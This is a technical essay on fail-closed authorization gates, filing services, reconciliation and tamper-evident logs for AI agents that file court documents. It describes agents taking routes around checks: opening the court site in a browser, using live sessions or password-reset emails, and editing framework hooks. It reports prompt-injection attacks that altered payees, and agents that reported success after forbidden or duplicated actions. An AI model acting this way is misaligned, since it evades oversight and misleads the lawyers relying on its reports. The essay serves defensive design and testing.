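
### Who holds the filing credential

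An agent can bypass all of these precautions if it has the password to the filing account. If its filing tool returns an error, the agent may try another way to finish its task, such as opening the court's website in a browser. It can then log in and file there without calling the gate.

The credential therefore belongs at the enforcement point, in a small filing service that runs on a separate computer:

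1. The agent sends its request to the gate.
2. If every check succeeds, the gate sends a permit to the filing service.
3. The filing service verifies the permit and compares it with the final document.
4. It retrieves the credential from a store that the agent cannot read, logs in and submits the document.
5. It returns the court's receipt to the agent, without the password or any data from the login session.

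The filing stays blocked if the gate, the filing service or the network fails, even if the firm did not predict the failure. If the gate crashes, the filing service receives no permit. If the filing service crashes, nobody logs in to file the document. If the network connection is lost, the agent cannot submit the document.

A browser that is still logged in is as good a credential as a password, and so is the secret that generates one-time codes. An agent that can read the partner's email may also be able to request a password reset and follow the link. This route deserves particular attention because many firms would want an agent to read email. The firm can send reset messages for court accounts to a separate mailbox.

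Some systems keep passwords away from the agent by having a proxy add them to outgoing requests. This prevents the agent from leaking a password, but the agent can still use the account by sending requests through the proxy. Das lists this misuse of secrets held by a proxy as a threat. The proxy has to require a permit before it adds the password, or it becomes another confused deputy.

A cautious reading of the district courts' rules suggests that a person has to log in to the court's system. Where this applies, that person takes over the fourth step. The firm's software should give them the final document only after the gate has issued a permit, and the agent must have no access to their browser.

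### Where to stop the action

A firm can place the enforcement point in the software that runs the agent, in a proxy on the network, or in the system that receives the action.

| Place | What it can see | How an action could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent framework | The tool's name and parameters | Through a shell command, a browser or a tool without a hook |
| Proxy | The network requests that pass through it | Through a connection that does not use the proxy |
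| Receiving system | The action in its final form | Only through an entrance that lacks the check |

A hook in the agent framework is the easiest to install, and it receives the request in a readable form. But it runs close to the agent, sometimes under the same user account, so an agent that can edit files may be able to change or remove it.

A proxy is harder to tamper with because it runs separately. According to *Envoy ext_authz*, a blog post by the authorization software vendor Cerbos, Envoy pauses every matching request and sends its address, method, headers and some information about the sender to the decision service. That may be enough to recognize a filing but not to identify the document. Envoy can also forward the request's body, but administrators can limit how much of it is sent, and a gate that received only the beginning of a motion could not compute the hash of the whole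 file.

The check is strongest inside the receiving system because every route leads there. A firm can put it in its own email server, signing platform or document store, but not in a court's filing system. For court filings, the closest substitute is the filing service described above, provided that no other program has the credential.

Wherever the check runs, it has to apply to what is sent. *Breaking the Apple-Siri EU DMA Deadlock Without Sacrificing Privacy or Security* (Das, 2026), a related draft, gives an example from phones. A secure chip approves a message to one address, and a compromised operating system then changes the recipient before the message leaves. The approval was sound, but nothing compared it with the message the phone sent. A filing service has the same weakness if it accepts a valid permit and then uploads whatever file is in the folder.

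Checking in more than one place makes sense if each check has a clear job. The hook can catch mistakes early and give the agent a reason it can act on, while the filing service ensures that the gate fails closed. If the hook fails open, the firm loses some convenience but no protection.

Standard interfaces make it easier to connect a gate's enforcement point to its decision service. Cerbos reports that the OpenID Foundation, a standards organization, finalized its Authorization API 1.0 in January 2026. The API defines how the enforcement point requests a decision, but not how the decision service gets its facts, so a gate could follow the standard and still treat a missing consent record as "no objection".

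### Actions with several steps

For an appeal, the agent might file the notice, pay the fee, order a transcript of the hearing and send the client the receipts. A separate permit for each step would not ensure that the steps happen in the right order, or that the agent stops if one goes wrong.

Weng, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *From Neural Intent to Cryptographic Authorization*, propose a system that authorizes the whole series in advance. A member of staff writes a template for each step. The template names the tool, fixes some parameters and restricts others, for example to a list of approved recipients. The templates then form a chain in which each block contains the hash of the next one:

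Bᵢ = templateᵢ ‖ H(Bᵢ₊₁)

The symbol ‖ means the two parts are joined. The last block ends in zeros because nothing follows it. The staff member signs the hash of the first block together with the number of blocks. One signature protects the entire series because changing, adding, removing or reordering a step changes a hash.

When the agent starts work, the system releases one template at a time. A tool call goes through only if it fits the current template, and the next template stays locked until a call does. The matching rule depends on the parameter's type. A case number must match exactly, while recipients can be listed in any order. Payments can also be listed in any order, but two equal payments can't be merged into one.

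Weng and colleagues call the system's behaviour after a failure "fail-closed traceability":

- The system releases no later steps.
- If it had already released the current step, the agent may try that step again, but only with parameters that fit the template.
- Completed steps remain as they are, and the system adds the failure to a protected log.

If the agent files the notice of appeal, pays the fee and then tries to order the transcript from the wrong reporter, the gate blocks the order. The receipts remain pending and the appeal stays on file, so the client loses only some time.

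Stopping partway through a series of steps is safe only if each intermediate state is acceptable. For example, an agent might carry out a settlement by dismissing the client's claim and then collecting the payment. If the collection fails, the client has given up the claim and received no money, and the system does not undo the dismissal. The lawyer who plans the series should therefore put the step that is hardest to reverse as late as possible and make it depend on proof that the earlier steps succeeded.

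One test by Weng and colleagues resembles a filing in the wrong case, because the agent used the right tool with the wrong parameters. In 85 financial tasks, agents encountered hidden instructions to change details such as the payee or the amount. No attack succeeded with the system in place. Without it, the attack succeeded in 51.8% of runs with DeepSeek-Chat, 100% with GPT-4o-mini and 9.4% with GPT-5 Reasoning. The GPT-5 Reasoning figure is misleadingly low, because the model produced a usable call in only 12 tasks, and 8 of those calls followed the attacker's instructions.

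The stricter checks also seem to have reduced the amount of useful work completed. On 30 office tasks without attacks, the average score for partial completion fell from 32.8% to 26.9%. The number of fully completed tasks fell from five to four, a difference that could easily be chance. The design's main restriction is that someone has to know the steps in advance. Weng and colleagues exclude open-ended agents that choose their tools and parameters as they go, so the design suits an appeal checklist better than a negotiation.

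### Whether low-risk actions may fail open

Blocking every action during an outage would also stop research and drafting. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) describes an architecture that varies the response with the risk. One component proposes an action, a second estimates how safe it is, and an enforcement layer decides whether it may run. If the estimate does not arrive in time, the enforcement layer blocks high-risk actions, including irreversible ones. It may let lower-risk actions proceed, but only if it logs them and refers them for review. After repeated failures, a "circuit breaker" puts the whole system into a restricted mode.

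Letting low-risk actions continue during an outage is reasonable for legal work too, since searching case law then harms nobody, and the gate's decision rule already lets routine actions run without a permit. But the gate must confirm that an action is low-risk before letting it through. If the risk table is unavailable, no action counts as low-risk. An outage of the matter register can also make a dangerous action look routine, such as saving a draft to a folder that is shared with opposing counsel.

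The logging requirement matters just as much, because Malomgré and Simoens let a lower-risk action fail open only if it is logged. If the log is also down, the action should wait. Their "escalation" comes too late to stop an action that has already failed open, like AgentTrust's warnings.

In Das's stricter approach, frequent low-risk actions may use a faster check based on stored rules but never skip the final verification. Requiring this verification would be excessive for reading case law, but it suits borderline actions such as sending a routine scheduling email to a court clerk. A firm that is unsure about a type of action can start by blocking it during outages and relax the rule if the refusals cause real trouble.

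There is little evidence on how well the tiered approach works in practice. Malomgré and Simoens tested their architecture in two demonstrations, one of them a simulated patient-messaging service with 15 cases. They do not claim that either demonstration shows the architecture is safe in production.

### A test plan

The only convincing way to test whether a gate fails closed is to cause faults and see whether any filings get through. The tester needs a copy of the firm's system connected to a fake court that accepts and counts filings. The tester judges the gate by that count, because a motion can reach the fake court even when the screen says "refused".

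The tester begins with a valid request, which the gate should allow. Without this step, a system that can't file anything would pass every later test. The tester then breaks one thing at a time, sends the same request, and repairs the fault before moving on:

| What to break | How | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Identity service | Switch it off | Refusal |
| Matter register | Delete the names of the parties | Escalation to the responsible lawyer |
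| Approval system | Delay its answer beyond the time limit | No permit until the approval is confirmed |
| Docket | Supply last week's copy | No permit until the gate has a current copy |
| Risk table | Remove the entry for the action | Treatment as the highest class |
| Rules | Load an empty file, then an expired one | Refusal both times |
| Approval queue | Fill it with requests from another matter | The request still reaches the approver |
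| Log | Fill its disk | No permit |
| Gate | Stop it halfway through a check | No permit |
| Filing service | Stop it just before it logs in | No filing |
| Override | Have the agent try to use it | Refusal and an alert |

The fake court's count should stay at zero in every row while the fault lasts. After each repair, the original request should succeed, because someone will be tempted to switch off a gate that stays stuck. Real outages often affect several services at once, so the tester should also break the components in pairs. Eleven components make 55 pairs, which software can test overnight.

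The decision rule needs its own test. The tester replaces the four checks with dummies that return fixed answers, runs all 81 combinations of answers, and compares the verdicts with those the correct rule would give. In a second run, nobody is named who can supply the missing facts, and every escalation should become a refusal.

Das's published test suite is a useful model for testing permits. It obtains a permit for one action, changes one detail, such as the destination or the tool, and checks that the permit no longer works. Another test tries to use one permit 100 times at once and requires exactly one attempt to succeed. Das reports that all 58 tests passed, but Das wrote both the tests and the software, and everything ran as ordinary Python code without the protected hardware the design calls for. The gate also needs separate tests for losing the court's reply after a filing, because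 the agent may file again. Xu and colleagues created similar faults.

Das acknowledges that a software library cannot prove that it guards every path to an action. The tester therefore has to look for ways around the gate, using the agent's own computer and access. The tester tries to open the court's login page, searches every file, browser and mailbox within the agent's reach for a password, live session or reset link, and tries to send the motion to opposing counsel from an ordinary email account. If any of these attempts succeeds, the gate fails the test, even if all the others fail.

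The firm should repeat the plan after every update to the agent framework, the proxy or the gate, with the settings it uses in daily work. An update can replace a setting without changing anything users see, and a gate that now fails open will still approve and refuse correctly while all its services are running.

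## Carrying out the action once and recording what happened

On 25 March, the gate issues a permit for the notice of appeal. The filing service logs in to the court's system, uploads the document and submits it. The connection drops before the court replies, so nobody at the firm knows whether the appeal is on file.

| What happened | What the docket shows | If the service files again | If the firm assumes success |
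|---|---|---|---|
| The request never reached the court | Nothing | One notice | No notice, and the client loses the appeal |
| The court filed the notice, but its reply got lost | The notice | Two notices | One notice |
| The court's system is still processing the request | Nothing yet | Two notices | One notice |

Filing again and assuming success are each wrong in some rows, so the service should read the docket before doing anything else. Comparing its own record with the receiving system's is called reconciliation.

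### Why the firm cannot assume success

In Franklin v. McHugh (2015), a lawyer tried to file a notice of appeal electronically on 23 October and learned on 28 October that it had never been filed. According to Tucker Arensberg's *The Last Screen*, the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit noted that he could still have asked the district court for an extension. Without one, the appeal was too late. The article advises lawyers to stay logged in until they receive a notice of electronic filing with the docket number.

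The Fifth Circuit followed Franklin in Sudduth v. Texas Health & Human Services Commission. Sudduth's lawyer apparently ran into technical problems while filing on the 30th day, and the system generated its notice the next day. Mondaq's *The Appeal Filing Opera Ain't Over Until the E-Filing System Sings* explains that the court dismissed the appeal because the filing counted from that notice. An agent that submits a filing at 11:58 p.m. on the last day could be late for the same reason.

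Emails from the court are weaker evidence than the docket of whether a filing went through. For three days in January 2025, a nationwide fault stopped some filing notices from reaching their recipients, according to the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of South Carolina (2025). The court later resent the missing notices and told people to ignore duplicates. According to PACER, a clerk who corrects a docket entry may also send a second notice. The emails therefore don't prove that a filing failed when one is missing or that the agent filed twice when a second one arrives.

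The text of an email can also mislead. Robins Kaplan describes how AT&T's lawyers missed the deadline to appeal a $40 million patent verdict. An email notice had arrived with the order that started the appeal period, but its text did not specifically mention that order. Software that monitors a case should open the documents that come with each notice.

### Checking before trying again

*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) describes a software wrapper that, when an action's outcome is unclear, checks the result before repeating the action. If the check returns "true", the wrapper stops; if "false", it tries again; if "unknown", it waits and checks again. The check has to cover the whole result, because an action may have only partly succeeded. For example, a sanctions motion may appear on the docket with two of its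 exhibits missing.

When the wrapper runs out of retries, it reports "failure" even if its last check returned "unknown". This would be wrong for legal work, because a lawyer who reads "failure" may file again and create a duplicate.

A filing service could adapt the method as follows:

1. Before submitting, save the matter, the document's hash, the permit and the time, with the status "in progress".
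2. Submit the document.
3. If the court's receipt arrives, save it and change the status to "filed".
4. If no receipt arrives, change the status to "unknown" and block any new permit for the same filing.
5. Read the docket and look for the document, its attachments and the filer's name.
6. If the filing is there, save the docket entry and change the status to "filed".
7. If it is not, wait and read the docket again, then ask a named person to call the clerk or decide whether to refile.

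The first step matters most after a crash, because without a saved record of the attempt, nothing would trigger a search when the service restarts.

Some electronic filing systems have another intermediate state, because a clerk reviews each filing before accepting it. OASIS's *Electronic Court Filing Version 5.01* (2023), a technical standard for such systems, includes a message sent to the filer when this review is complete. The standard also includes a query for a filing's status, but a participant in a 2018 OASIS mailing list discussion complained that it was ambiguous about the different kinds of filing identifier. The service should save every identifier it receives, since it may need a particular one to look up the filing later.

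### Requests that are still on their way

Checking the docket does not prevent a duplicate filing if the first request is still in transit. Suppose the service submits a notice at 10:15, gets no reply, finds nothing on the docket at 10:17 and files again at 10:18. If the first request arrives at 10:20, the court will have two notices.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that checking cannot rule this out unless the delay has a known limit. Until a delayed request takes effect, it looks exactly like a lost one, so any method that always refiles a lost request within a fixed period will also refile a delayed one if the delay is long enough. If the receiving system guarantees that requests take effect within Δ seconds and appear in its records within another λ seconds, waiting Δ + λ seconds before checking solves the problem. Li notes that few systems document such a limit.

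The usual remedy is to make the request idempotent, so that repeating it has no further effect. The sender attaches a unique key to the request and reuses that key for every retry. The receiving system acts on the first request it receives with that key and answers any others, including delayed ones, with the original result.

Li measured the effect of keys in 25,930 test runs with nine recent models. The agents posted messages, charged customers and opened support tickets in a simulation that introduced faults. When told to act exactly once, the strongest models duplicated an action in 0.5% of runs if only the reply was lost, because they checked before retrying. The rate was 56% if the request was still in transit and 74% if the network delivered the request twice. The overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4% when every action that changed something accepted a key.

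The key has to stay the same across retries. Mansoor and colleagues calculate theirs from the agent, the action, its contents and a block of time. If an agent proposed the same filing again the next morning, the new time block would change the key. A law firm could calculate the key from the approval instead, since one approval covers one filing.

A firm can require keys in its own email server and signing platform, but not for a civil filing in federal court, because PACER documents no interface through which software could send a key. After a lost connection, the firm may have to choose between risking a duplicate and risking a missed filing. For a notice of appeal near the deadline, a lawyer should refile, because a missing notice may end the case, while a duplicate may mean a second fee and a call to the clerk. For a settlement payment, the firm should wait and ask the bank whether the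 first payment went through, because recovering a second one depends on the opponent's cooperation.

### Xu's fault-injection study

The most detailed test of these safeguards together is a preprint from November 2026. Xu (2026), in *Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, built software that carries out agents' actions and deliberately made it fail. The full version had five safeguards:

- fail-closed authorization
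- a ledger, which records each action before and after the software sends it
- idempotency at the receiving system
- reconciliation after a crash
- sealed evidence, meaning records that reveal later changes.

Xu compared it with three simpler versions, one of which failed open, and with three versions that each lacked one safeguard or group of safeguards.

The actions came from 96 model responses that Xu had captured in advance from 24 invented cases. Every version received the same responses, so differences between models could not affect the comparison. The actions added an alert, updated a support ticket or changed the status of a case. A separate database recorded what happened at the receiving system.

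The ten classes of fault were invalid authority, a crash after the ledger had reserved an action, a crash just before the action took effect, a lost or late reply, a crash just after the action took effect, a failure to write evidence, a failure to complete the ledger entry, a pause or sudden stop, a replayed request, and tampering with the evidence. Xu ran 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. The counts below were the same on both:

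| Missing safeguard | What Xu counted | Without it | Full version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed authorization | Unauthorized actions that took effect | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Protection against repeats (each simpler version) | Actions that took effect more than once | 117 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Ledger | Successful recoveries | 200 of 300 | 300 of 300 |
| Reconciliation | Crashes that left the outcome unclear | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
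| Sealed evidence | Tampering that the software detected | 0 of 89 | 89 of 89 |

The reconciliation result explains the paper's title. Without reconciliation, the software never repeated an action, but after every crash it could not determine whether the action had taken effect. A law firm using that software would not file its notice of appeal twice, but it might not discover until after the deadline that the notice had never been filed.

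Xu could not confirm that the lost-reply fault had occurred as planned in the first trials, so a second experiment tested it separately. The full version repeated no actions, while each simpler version repeated 66 of 100. The other 34 were all changes to a case's status, which the receiving system refused to make twice because the case was no longer in the required state. A firm can use the same check in its own software by letting an agent accept a settlement offer only while the offer is marked "open".

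The full set of safeguards ran at about one-seventh the speed of the version that failed open. Its slowest result was still three actions per second, or 10,800 an hour, far more than a law firm needs. Fail-closed authorization alone caused no measurable slowdown.

More seriously, the full version left the action unresolved in 75 of 100 trials in which the software could not save its evidence. The software saves this evidence after sending the action, so an action can take effect and still look unfinished in the ledger. A fail-closed gate saves a record before issuing a permit, but that record can't include the result. If the disk fills up between submission and receipt, the firm has to recover the result from the docket.

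These results are good evidence that the safeguards do different jobs, but weak evidence of how often they would help in practice. Xu is the only author, the preprint has had no peer review, and the code and full data are not public. Xu also built the receiving system, which supported idempotency, and ran each test on a single computer. The thousands of trials reused 24 cases, so they amount to far fewer independent tests. The results from the second platform show that the same software behaves consistently, but they don't show that another team could reproduce the findings.

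*Agent Mesh* (Shaikh, Bombarde and Pathak, 2026) examines 147 failures from real use of a platform where agents write software. For one kind of action outside its protected workspace, the platform prevented duplicates by recording a unique key for each attempt, and the database rejected any second attempt with the same key. Elsewhere in the system, an event log that nobody had cleared between runs accumulated 21 events over six runs, and a correct program failed its test because the test counted events from earlier runs. The team diagnosed its own platform, so the study provides little evidence about other systems. But a filing service could make a similar mistake if it treated last month's motion on the docket as proof that today's had gone through. It should match the date and the document as well as the title.

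### What a receipt should contain

Once the notice is on the docket, the firm needs a record that someone can check later. An opinion piece in Legal Reader argues that law firms should demand an "action receipt" before they let an agent change a matter's records or communicate outside the firm. Under this proposal, the systems that accept the action would generate the receipt, rather than the agent alone.

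Li's results support this. Agents reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs where they had duplicated an action. An agent bases its report on what it has seen, so it cannot report that the first filing succeeded if it never saw that happen.

The court cannot supply the whole receipt, however, because it doesn't know whether the client consented or which agent prepared the filing. The firm has to combine records from several systems:

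| Item | Source |
|---|---|
| Matter, action and recipient | The typed request that the gate approved |
| Agent, and the person it worked for | The gate's identity check |
| Client's consent and lawyer's approval | The approval system |
| Permit, with its time of issue and expiry | The gate |
| Hash of the document and time of submission | The filing service |
| Time of filing and docket number | The court's notice of electronic filing |
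| Final status | The filing service, after it has read the docket |

Refused and unclear actions need receipts too. If the gate refuses the sanctions motion on 20 March, the receipt should show the date of service the gate used, so that a lawyer can later check whether the refusal was right.

Legal Reader also recommends that receipts list the jobs that stopped when an authorization ended. An associate may close a chat with the agent while a message to outside counsel is still waiting in a queue. To test whether pending jobs stop, a firm can give an agent several harmless tasks, withdraw its permission, and then try to run each task.

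### Making changes to the log visible

A receipt is worth little if someone can quietly edit it. Suppose the partner approved a filing at 16:40, after the agent had submitted it at 16:30, and an employee changes the approval time to 16:20. A hash chain like the one in Weng and colleagues' system exposes the change if each log entry includes the hash of the one before:

hₙ = H(entryₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁)

If the approval is entry 40, changing it changes h₄₀, which no longer matches the value stored in entry 41. To hide the change, the employee would have to recalculate every later hash.

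An employee with full access to the log could rewrite it. Digital signatures make this harder, because the employee would also need the signing key. The firm can also send the latest hash to an outside timestamping service at regular intervals, which is called anchoring. The employee cannot alter the copy held there, so a rewritten log would no longer match it. Anchoring does not protect entries newer than the last anchor, so with daily anchoring someone could have almost a day to rewrite them.

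Neither method detects an event that the software never recorded. One remedy is to log every attempt before it begins and later check that each attempt has exactly one outcome:

attempts = successes + refusals + errors

If the log shows 200 attempts, 180 successes, 15 refusals and 4 errors, one outcome is missing.

### The legal AI provenance draft

This equation comes from *Verifiable AI Provenance (VAP) Framework and Legal AI Profile (LAP)* (Yamakawa, 2026), a proposal for tamper-evident records of legal AI. Yamakawa edited it for AILEX, a Japanese company. Like Das's paper, it is an individual Internet-Draft without the IETF's endorsement, and the IETF now lists it as expired and archived.

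The draft covers legal questions, document drafting and fact checks. It has no event type for submitting a document to a court, so a firm would have to add one. If an outcome is still missing after a grace period of at most five minutes, the software may record a timeout as an error to balance the equation. When the reply to a filing is lost, "error" could be false, because the document may be on the docket. The firm should therefore also add "unknown" as a fourth outcome and replace it once someone has confirmed the result.

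The draft defines four levels of enforcement for AI output that no lawyer has reviewed:

| Level | Name | What the software does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Metric Only | Reports how much output lawyers have reviewed |
| 1 | Warn | Shows a warning, which the user must acknowledge before exporting the document |
| 2 | Gate | Blocks the export of high-risk documents until a lawyer approves or edits them |
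| 3 | Strict | Blocks the export of all unreviewed output, with no bypass |

By default, Level 2 applies to court filings, settlement and mediation documents, legal opinions for clients, and contracts. A lawyer can bypass the block by giving a reason, which the software records. The draft's highest compliance grade, "Gold", requires only Level 1, so a product could earn it and still let a user click through a warning and export an unreviewed motion. Levels 2 and 3 are closer to a gate, but they check only that a lawyer has reviewed the document, so they would not stop a well-written sanctions motion from going out on day 18.

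To detect careless approval, the draft also recommends flagging any approval given less than ten seconds after the AI produced the document. This would miss a partner who opens a motion an hour after the agent finished it and approves it in two seconds. Measuring from the moment the partner opens the document would be better, but the draft acknowledges that people can wait before clicking and that no technical mechanism can guarantee a thorough review.

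### What the records expose

A detailed log is itself a risk because it brings together information that the firm has a duty to protect. The record of a client's consent to a settlement might include the lawyer's advice that the case is weak. If the log covers the whole firm, anyone who can search it may be able to see information that an ethical wall is meant to keep from them.

Yamakawa's draft stores hashes of sensitive text instead of the text itself. This works well for long documents, but short items are easier to guess. A case number such as 2:25-cv-01847 ends in five digits, so someone who knew the court and the year could hash all 100,000 possibilities and look for a match. For case numbers, lawyers' registration numbers and parties' names, the draft therefore requires a keyed hash, which nobody can calculate without a secret key. Times and totals remain visible, so a burst of activity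 on one client's matter could suggest that a deal is close, even if every name is hidden.

Opponents may also ask for the log in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant material. Privilege generally protects what the client and the lawyer said to each other, but not the fact that someone filed a document at 10:15. Keeping times, identifiers and hashes in the log and legal advice in the matter file makes it easier to disclose the log without the advice.

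The draft has a useful method for disclosing only part of a log. The software combines the hashes of a batch of entries in pairs, then repeats this with the results until a single hash remains, which it anchors. To prove that an entry belongs to a batch of 1,000, the firm reveals only that entry and about ten hashes. It can therefore prove when it logged one client's filing without showing anyone the records of its other clients.

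Deleting sensitive text early reduces what a thief or an opponent can obtain, but the firm may need that text to defend itself. The draft proposes three stages. The firm first keeps the full content in encrypted form. It then deletes the working copy and leaves a recovery key for the encrypted backups with an independent custodian. Finally, it keeps only hashes. A hash can prove that a document is the one the partner approved, but only if somebody still has the document. The draft leaves each jurisdiction to decide whether hashes alone are sufficient evidence.

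How long to keep the records depends on who might need them. The draft's lowest grade, "Bronze", requires only six months of retention and keeps only hashes, while "Gold" requires ten years. Six months is too short for legal work, since a client who loses an appeal because of a missed deadline may sue the firm years later.

A firm that expects a lawsuit has to stop deleting relevant records, even if its usual schedule calls for deleting them. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a court can act against a party that did not take reasonable steps to keep electronic information it had a duty to preserve, if the information is lost and the party cannot replace it. The harshest penalties apply only if the party meant to deprive the other side of the information. The draft includes a "legal hold" for this purpose, which blocks deletion and records who imposed and lifted it.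 If the notice of appeal is not on the docket on 2 April, the firm should impose a hold that day, because its log may become evidence against it.

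## What tests show about gates and the legitimate work they block

A firm can learn about its gate's mistakes from its own log only after the gate is in use. Published tests give some idea of what to expect before then, although most involve banks, airlines and shops rather than law firms.

A gate can make two kinds of mistake, and each has its own rate:

miss rate = wrong actions allowed ÷ all wrong actions

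over-blocking rate = legitimate actions refused ÷ all legitimate actions

Filing the sanctions motion on day 18 would add to the miss rate, and refusing to file it on 24 March, with everything in order, would add to the over-blocking rate. A gate that refuses everything has a miss rate of zero and an over-blocking rate of 100%, so a test that reports only misses can make a useless gate look perfect. An escalation is neither mistake, but it takes a reviewer's time.

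### A contest to talk a banking agent into paying

Uchibeke tested the Open Agent Passport in a public hacking contest with a $5,000 prize. Participants tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorized transfers. The easiest and hardest of the five levels used the same model and gate software, but the easiest had permissive rules and the hardest restrictive ones. By March 2026, the gate had made 4,437 decisions in 1,151 sessions across all levels.

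| | Permissive rules | Restrictive rules |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 788 | 879 |
| Decisions by the gate | 586 | 1,911 |
| Successful attempts | 588 (74.6%) | 0 |

The first column has more successes than decisions because seven successes date from a trial period before the gate was fully connected. In 202 of the 788 attempts under permissive rules, the model never requested a transfer, so its own caution stopped about a quarter of the attempts and the gate stopped only five more.

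The two groups were not strictly comparable, because participants chose their own level. The people who chose the hardest level were more persistent, but that should have led to more successes, so persistence does not explain why none succeeded.

Uchibeke describes the restrictive rules in one place as "zero capabilities, $0 limit" and in another as permitting transfers to approved recipients within set limits. If they permitted no transfers, nobody could have won the contest, and disconnecting the transfer function would have worked equally well. The most common reason for the contest's 2,419 denials was that the agent lacked the capability it requested (1,453 denials), which fits the first description.

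Even on that reading, the contest shows that persuading the model does not change the gate's decision. In several sessions the model treated a transfer as legitimate and urgent, and the gate still blocked it. But Uchibeke reports no test with legitimate transfers, so the contest does not show how often the gate would block them. Uchibeke's company also built the system and ran the contest, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

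The gate failed closed on 173 malformed requests, denying them for reasons such as a missing required field. Of these, 150 came from the hardest level. Some participants may have hoped the gate would let through requests it could not read.

The gate was also fast enough that the delay doesn't matter for a court filing. Over 1,000 requests, the median decision took 53 milliseconds and 99% took less than 77, excluding network time. A version running on the user's own machine took a median of 174 milliseconds, mostly because it started a new program for each check.

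### Forbidden changes that cause no error

Most mistakes by agents involve no attacker. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied agents that serve simulated airline customers in τ²-bench, a public benchmark. The agent receives the airline's written policy and has tools for changing bookings, but the tools do not enforce the whole policy. For example, if the agent asks to cancel a non-refundable ticket, the cancellation tool checks that the reservation exists and then cancels it.

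Reddy and colleagues call it a silent policy violation when the tool returns no error, the agent reports success, and the database is wrong. In 78% of GPT-4o mini's failures, the database ended up in a wrong state without any tool error. A court's filing system could fail the same way if it accepted the sanctions motion on day 18 and issued an ordinary receipt.

The remedy was four short checks that can read the database but not change it. Each check either allows a proposed change or rejects it and returns a reason. Across 50 tasks with five runs each, the share of successful runs rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all five runs rose from 8% to 26%, which matters more to a firm that needs the same result every time. A second experiment with 15 new runs per task gave nearly the same improvement in successful runs, from 30.8% to 43.1%.

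Failed runs fell from 176 to 145 out of 250, but Reddy and colleagues do not report how many of the remaining 145 were silent violations. Blocking a violation does not complete the task. In one task, the agent repeated the forbidden request until the run ended, and it failed all five times.

GPT-5.2, a stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%. In 43 of 250 runs, it still proposed changes that the checks blocked. There was no second experiment with this model, and the confidence interval for the improvement went as low as 0.4 percentage points.

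The paper's audit of individual checks is its most useful part for anyone writing rules. The audit counts a block as wrong if the benchmark's reference solution makes the blocked change.

| Check | Blocks | Wrong blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Does the policy permit this cancellation? | 161 | 0 |
| Has the agent read the record first? | 90 | 20 |
| Does the baggage change follow the allowance? | 42 | 40 |
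| Does the number of passengers stay the same? | 9 | 0 |

The baggage check was almost always wrong, although it was as deterministic as the others. The cancellation check produced nearly all the benefit, and the agent did slightly better when Reddy and colleagues removed any of the other checks. A firm should therefore audit each rule separately, because a good overall result can hide a rule that only blocks legitimate work.

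In the audit, 60 of the 302 blocks, or about 20%, were wrong. The over-blocking rate, meaning the share of legitimate changes that were blocked, cannot be calculated because the paper does not report how many legitimate changes the agent proposed.

The experiment has two limits as evidence about fail-closed gates. Its checks failed open, meaning the software let a change through if a check crashed. Reddy and colleagues also used the same set of tasks to write and test the checks, so new tasks might expose more rules like the baggage one.

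In a comparison on eight retail tasks, where the shop's tools already reject forbidden changes, the checks did not help. Successes went from 40 to 37 out of 64, a difference that could be chance. A gate is useful where the receiving system accepts whatever it gets. A signing platform is probably such a system, since it cannot check whether a client agreed to a settlement.

### Checking each change or checking the stage of work

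The same rule can work or fail depending on where the software applies it. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 97 simulated banking tasks, under the rule that an agent must verify the customer's identity before changing anything.

The researchers compared three designs using the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro. The baseline agent had only its ordinary instructions. A second agent moved through fixed stages, such as verification, planning and execution, and software checked the customer's identity at the start of the execution stage. The third, PreconditionGateAgent, was like the baseline, but software intercepted every change and blocked it unless verification had succeeded.

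| Agent | Tasks with an unauthorized change | Success rate | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.3% | 0.462 | $0.0091 |
| Check at the start of a stage | 4.4% | 0.200 | $0.0155 |
| PreconditionGateAgent | 0.0% | 0.490 | $0.0224 |

The staged agent did no better than the baseline on unauthorized changes, because the software sometimes misidentified the agent's stage, and changes made in the wrong stage were never checked. The restrictions on each stage also more than halved the success rate. A law firm would risk the same missed checks if it checked a motion when the agent entered a "filing stage" instead of checking the filing call itself.

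None of the PreconditionGateAgent's 467 changes came before verification, but the software made such changes impossible, and the baseline had broken the rule in only four of its 93 usable tasks. The more informative result is that the gate did not visibly lower the success rate, which was 0.490 with the gate and 0.462 without it. That difference is too small to count as an improvement, since Lim and colleagues ran each task once and found that repeat runs could differ by about three tasks. The gate also more than doubled the cost, to about two cents per task.

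The test made the agents' task easier by placing all the documents they needed in the prompt. When agents had to search for the documents themselves, the baseline's success rate fell to 0.211. Lim and colleagues did not test the PreconditionGateAgent under those conditions.

Some models need a gate much more than others. Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unauthorized change in 41.7% of tasks. Adding written guidance to its prompt reduced that rate to 15.6% but also lowered the model's success rate from 0.250 to 0.156.

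These rates also depend on which language model plays the customer. When Lim and colleagues replaced a weak customer model with a stronger one, the rate of unauthorized changes by the same banking agent, Qwen3.5-Flash, fell from 32.0% to 10.4%. Two vendors using different customer models could therefore publish very different violation rates for the same product without either making a mistake.

### Rules that depend on earlier steps

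Whether an action is legitimate often depends on what came before it. PCAS (Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems), by Palumbo and colleagues, expresses rules about this history in a language derived from Datalog, in which a rule can refer to other rules or to itself. For example, a rule could say that an associate's authority is valid if the partner granted it, or if someone with valid authority passed it on. According to Uchibeke, PCAS raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% across several leading models, with no violations in the runs it monitored. Uchibeke does not explain how these two results fit together, so the 93% figure does not establish that PCAS missed 7% of violations.

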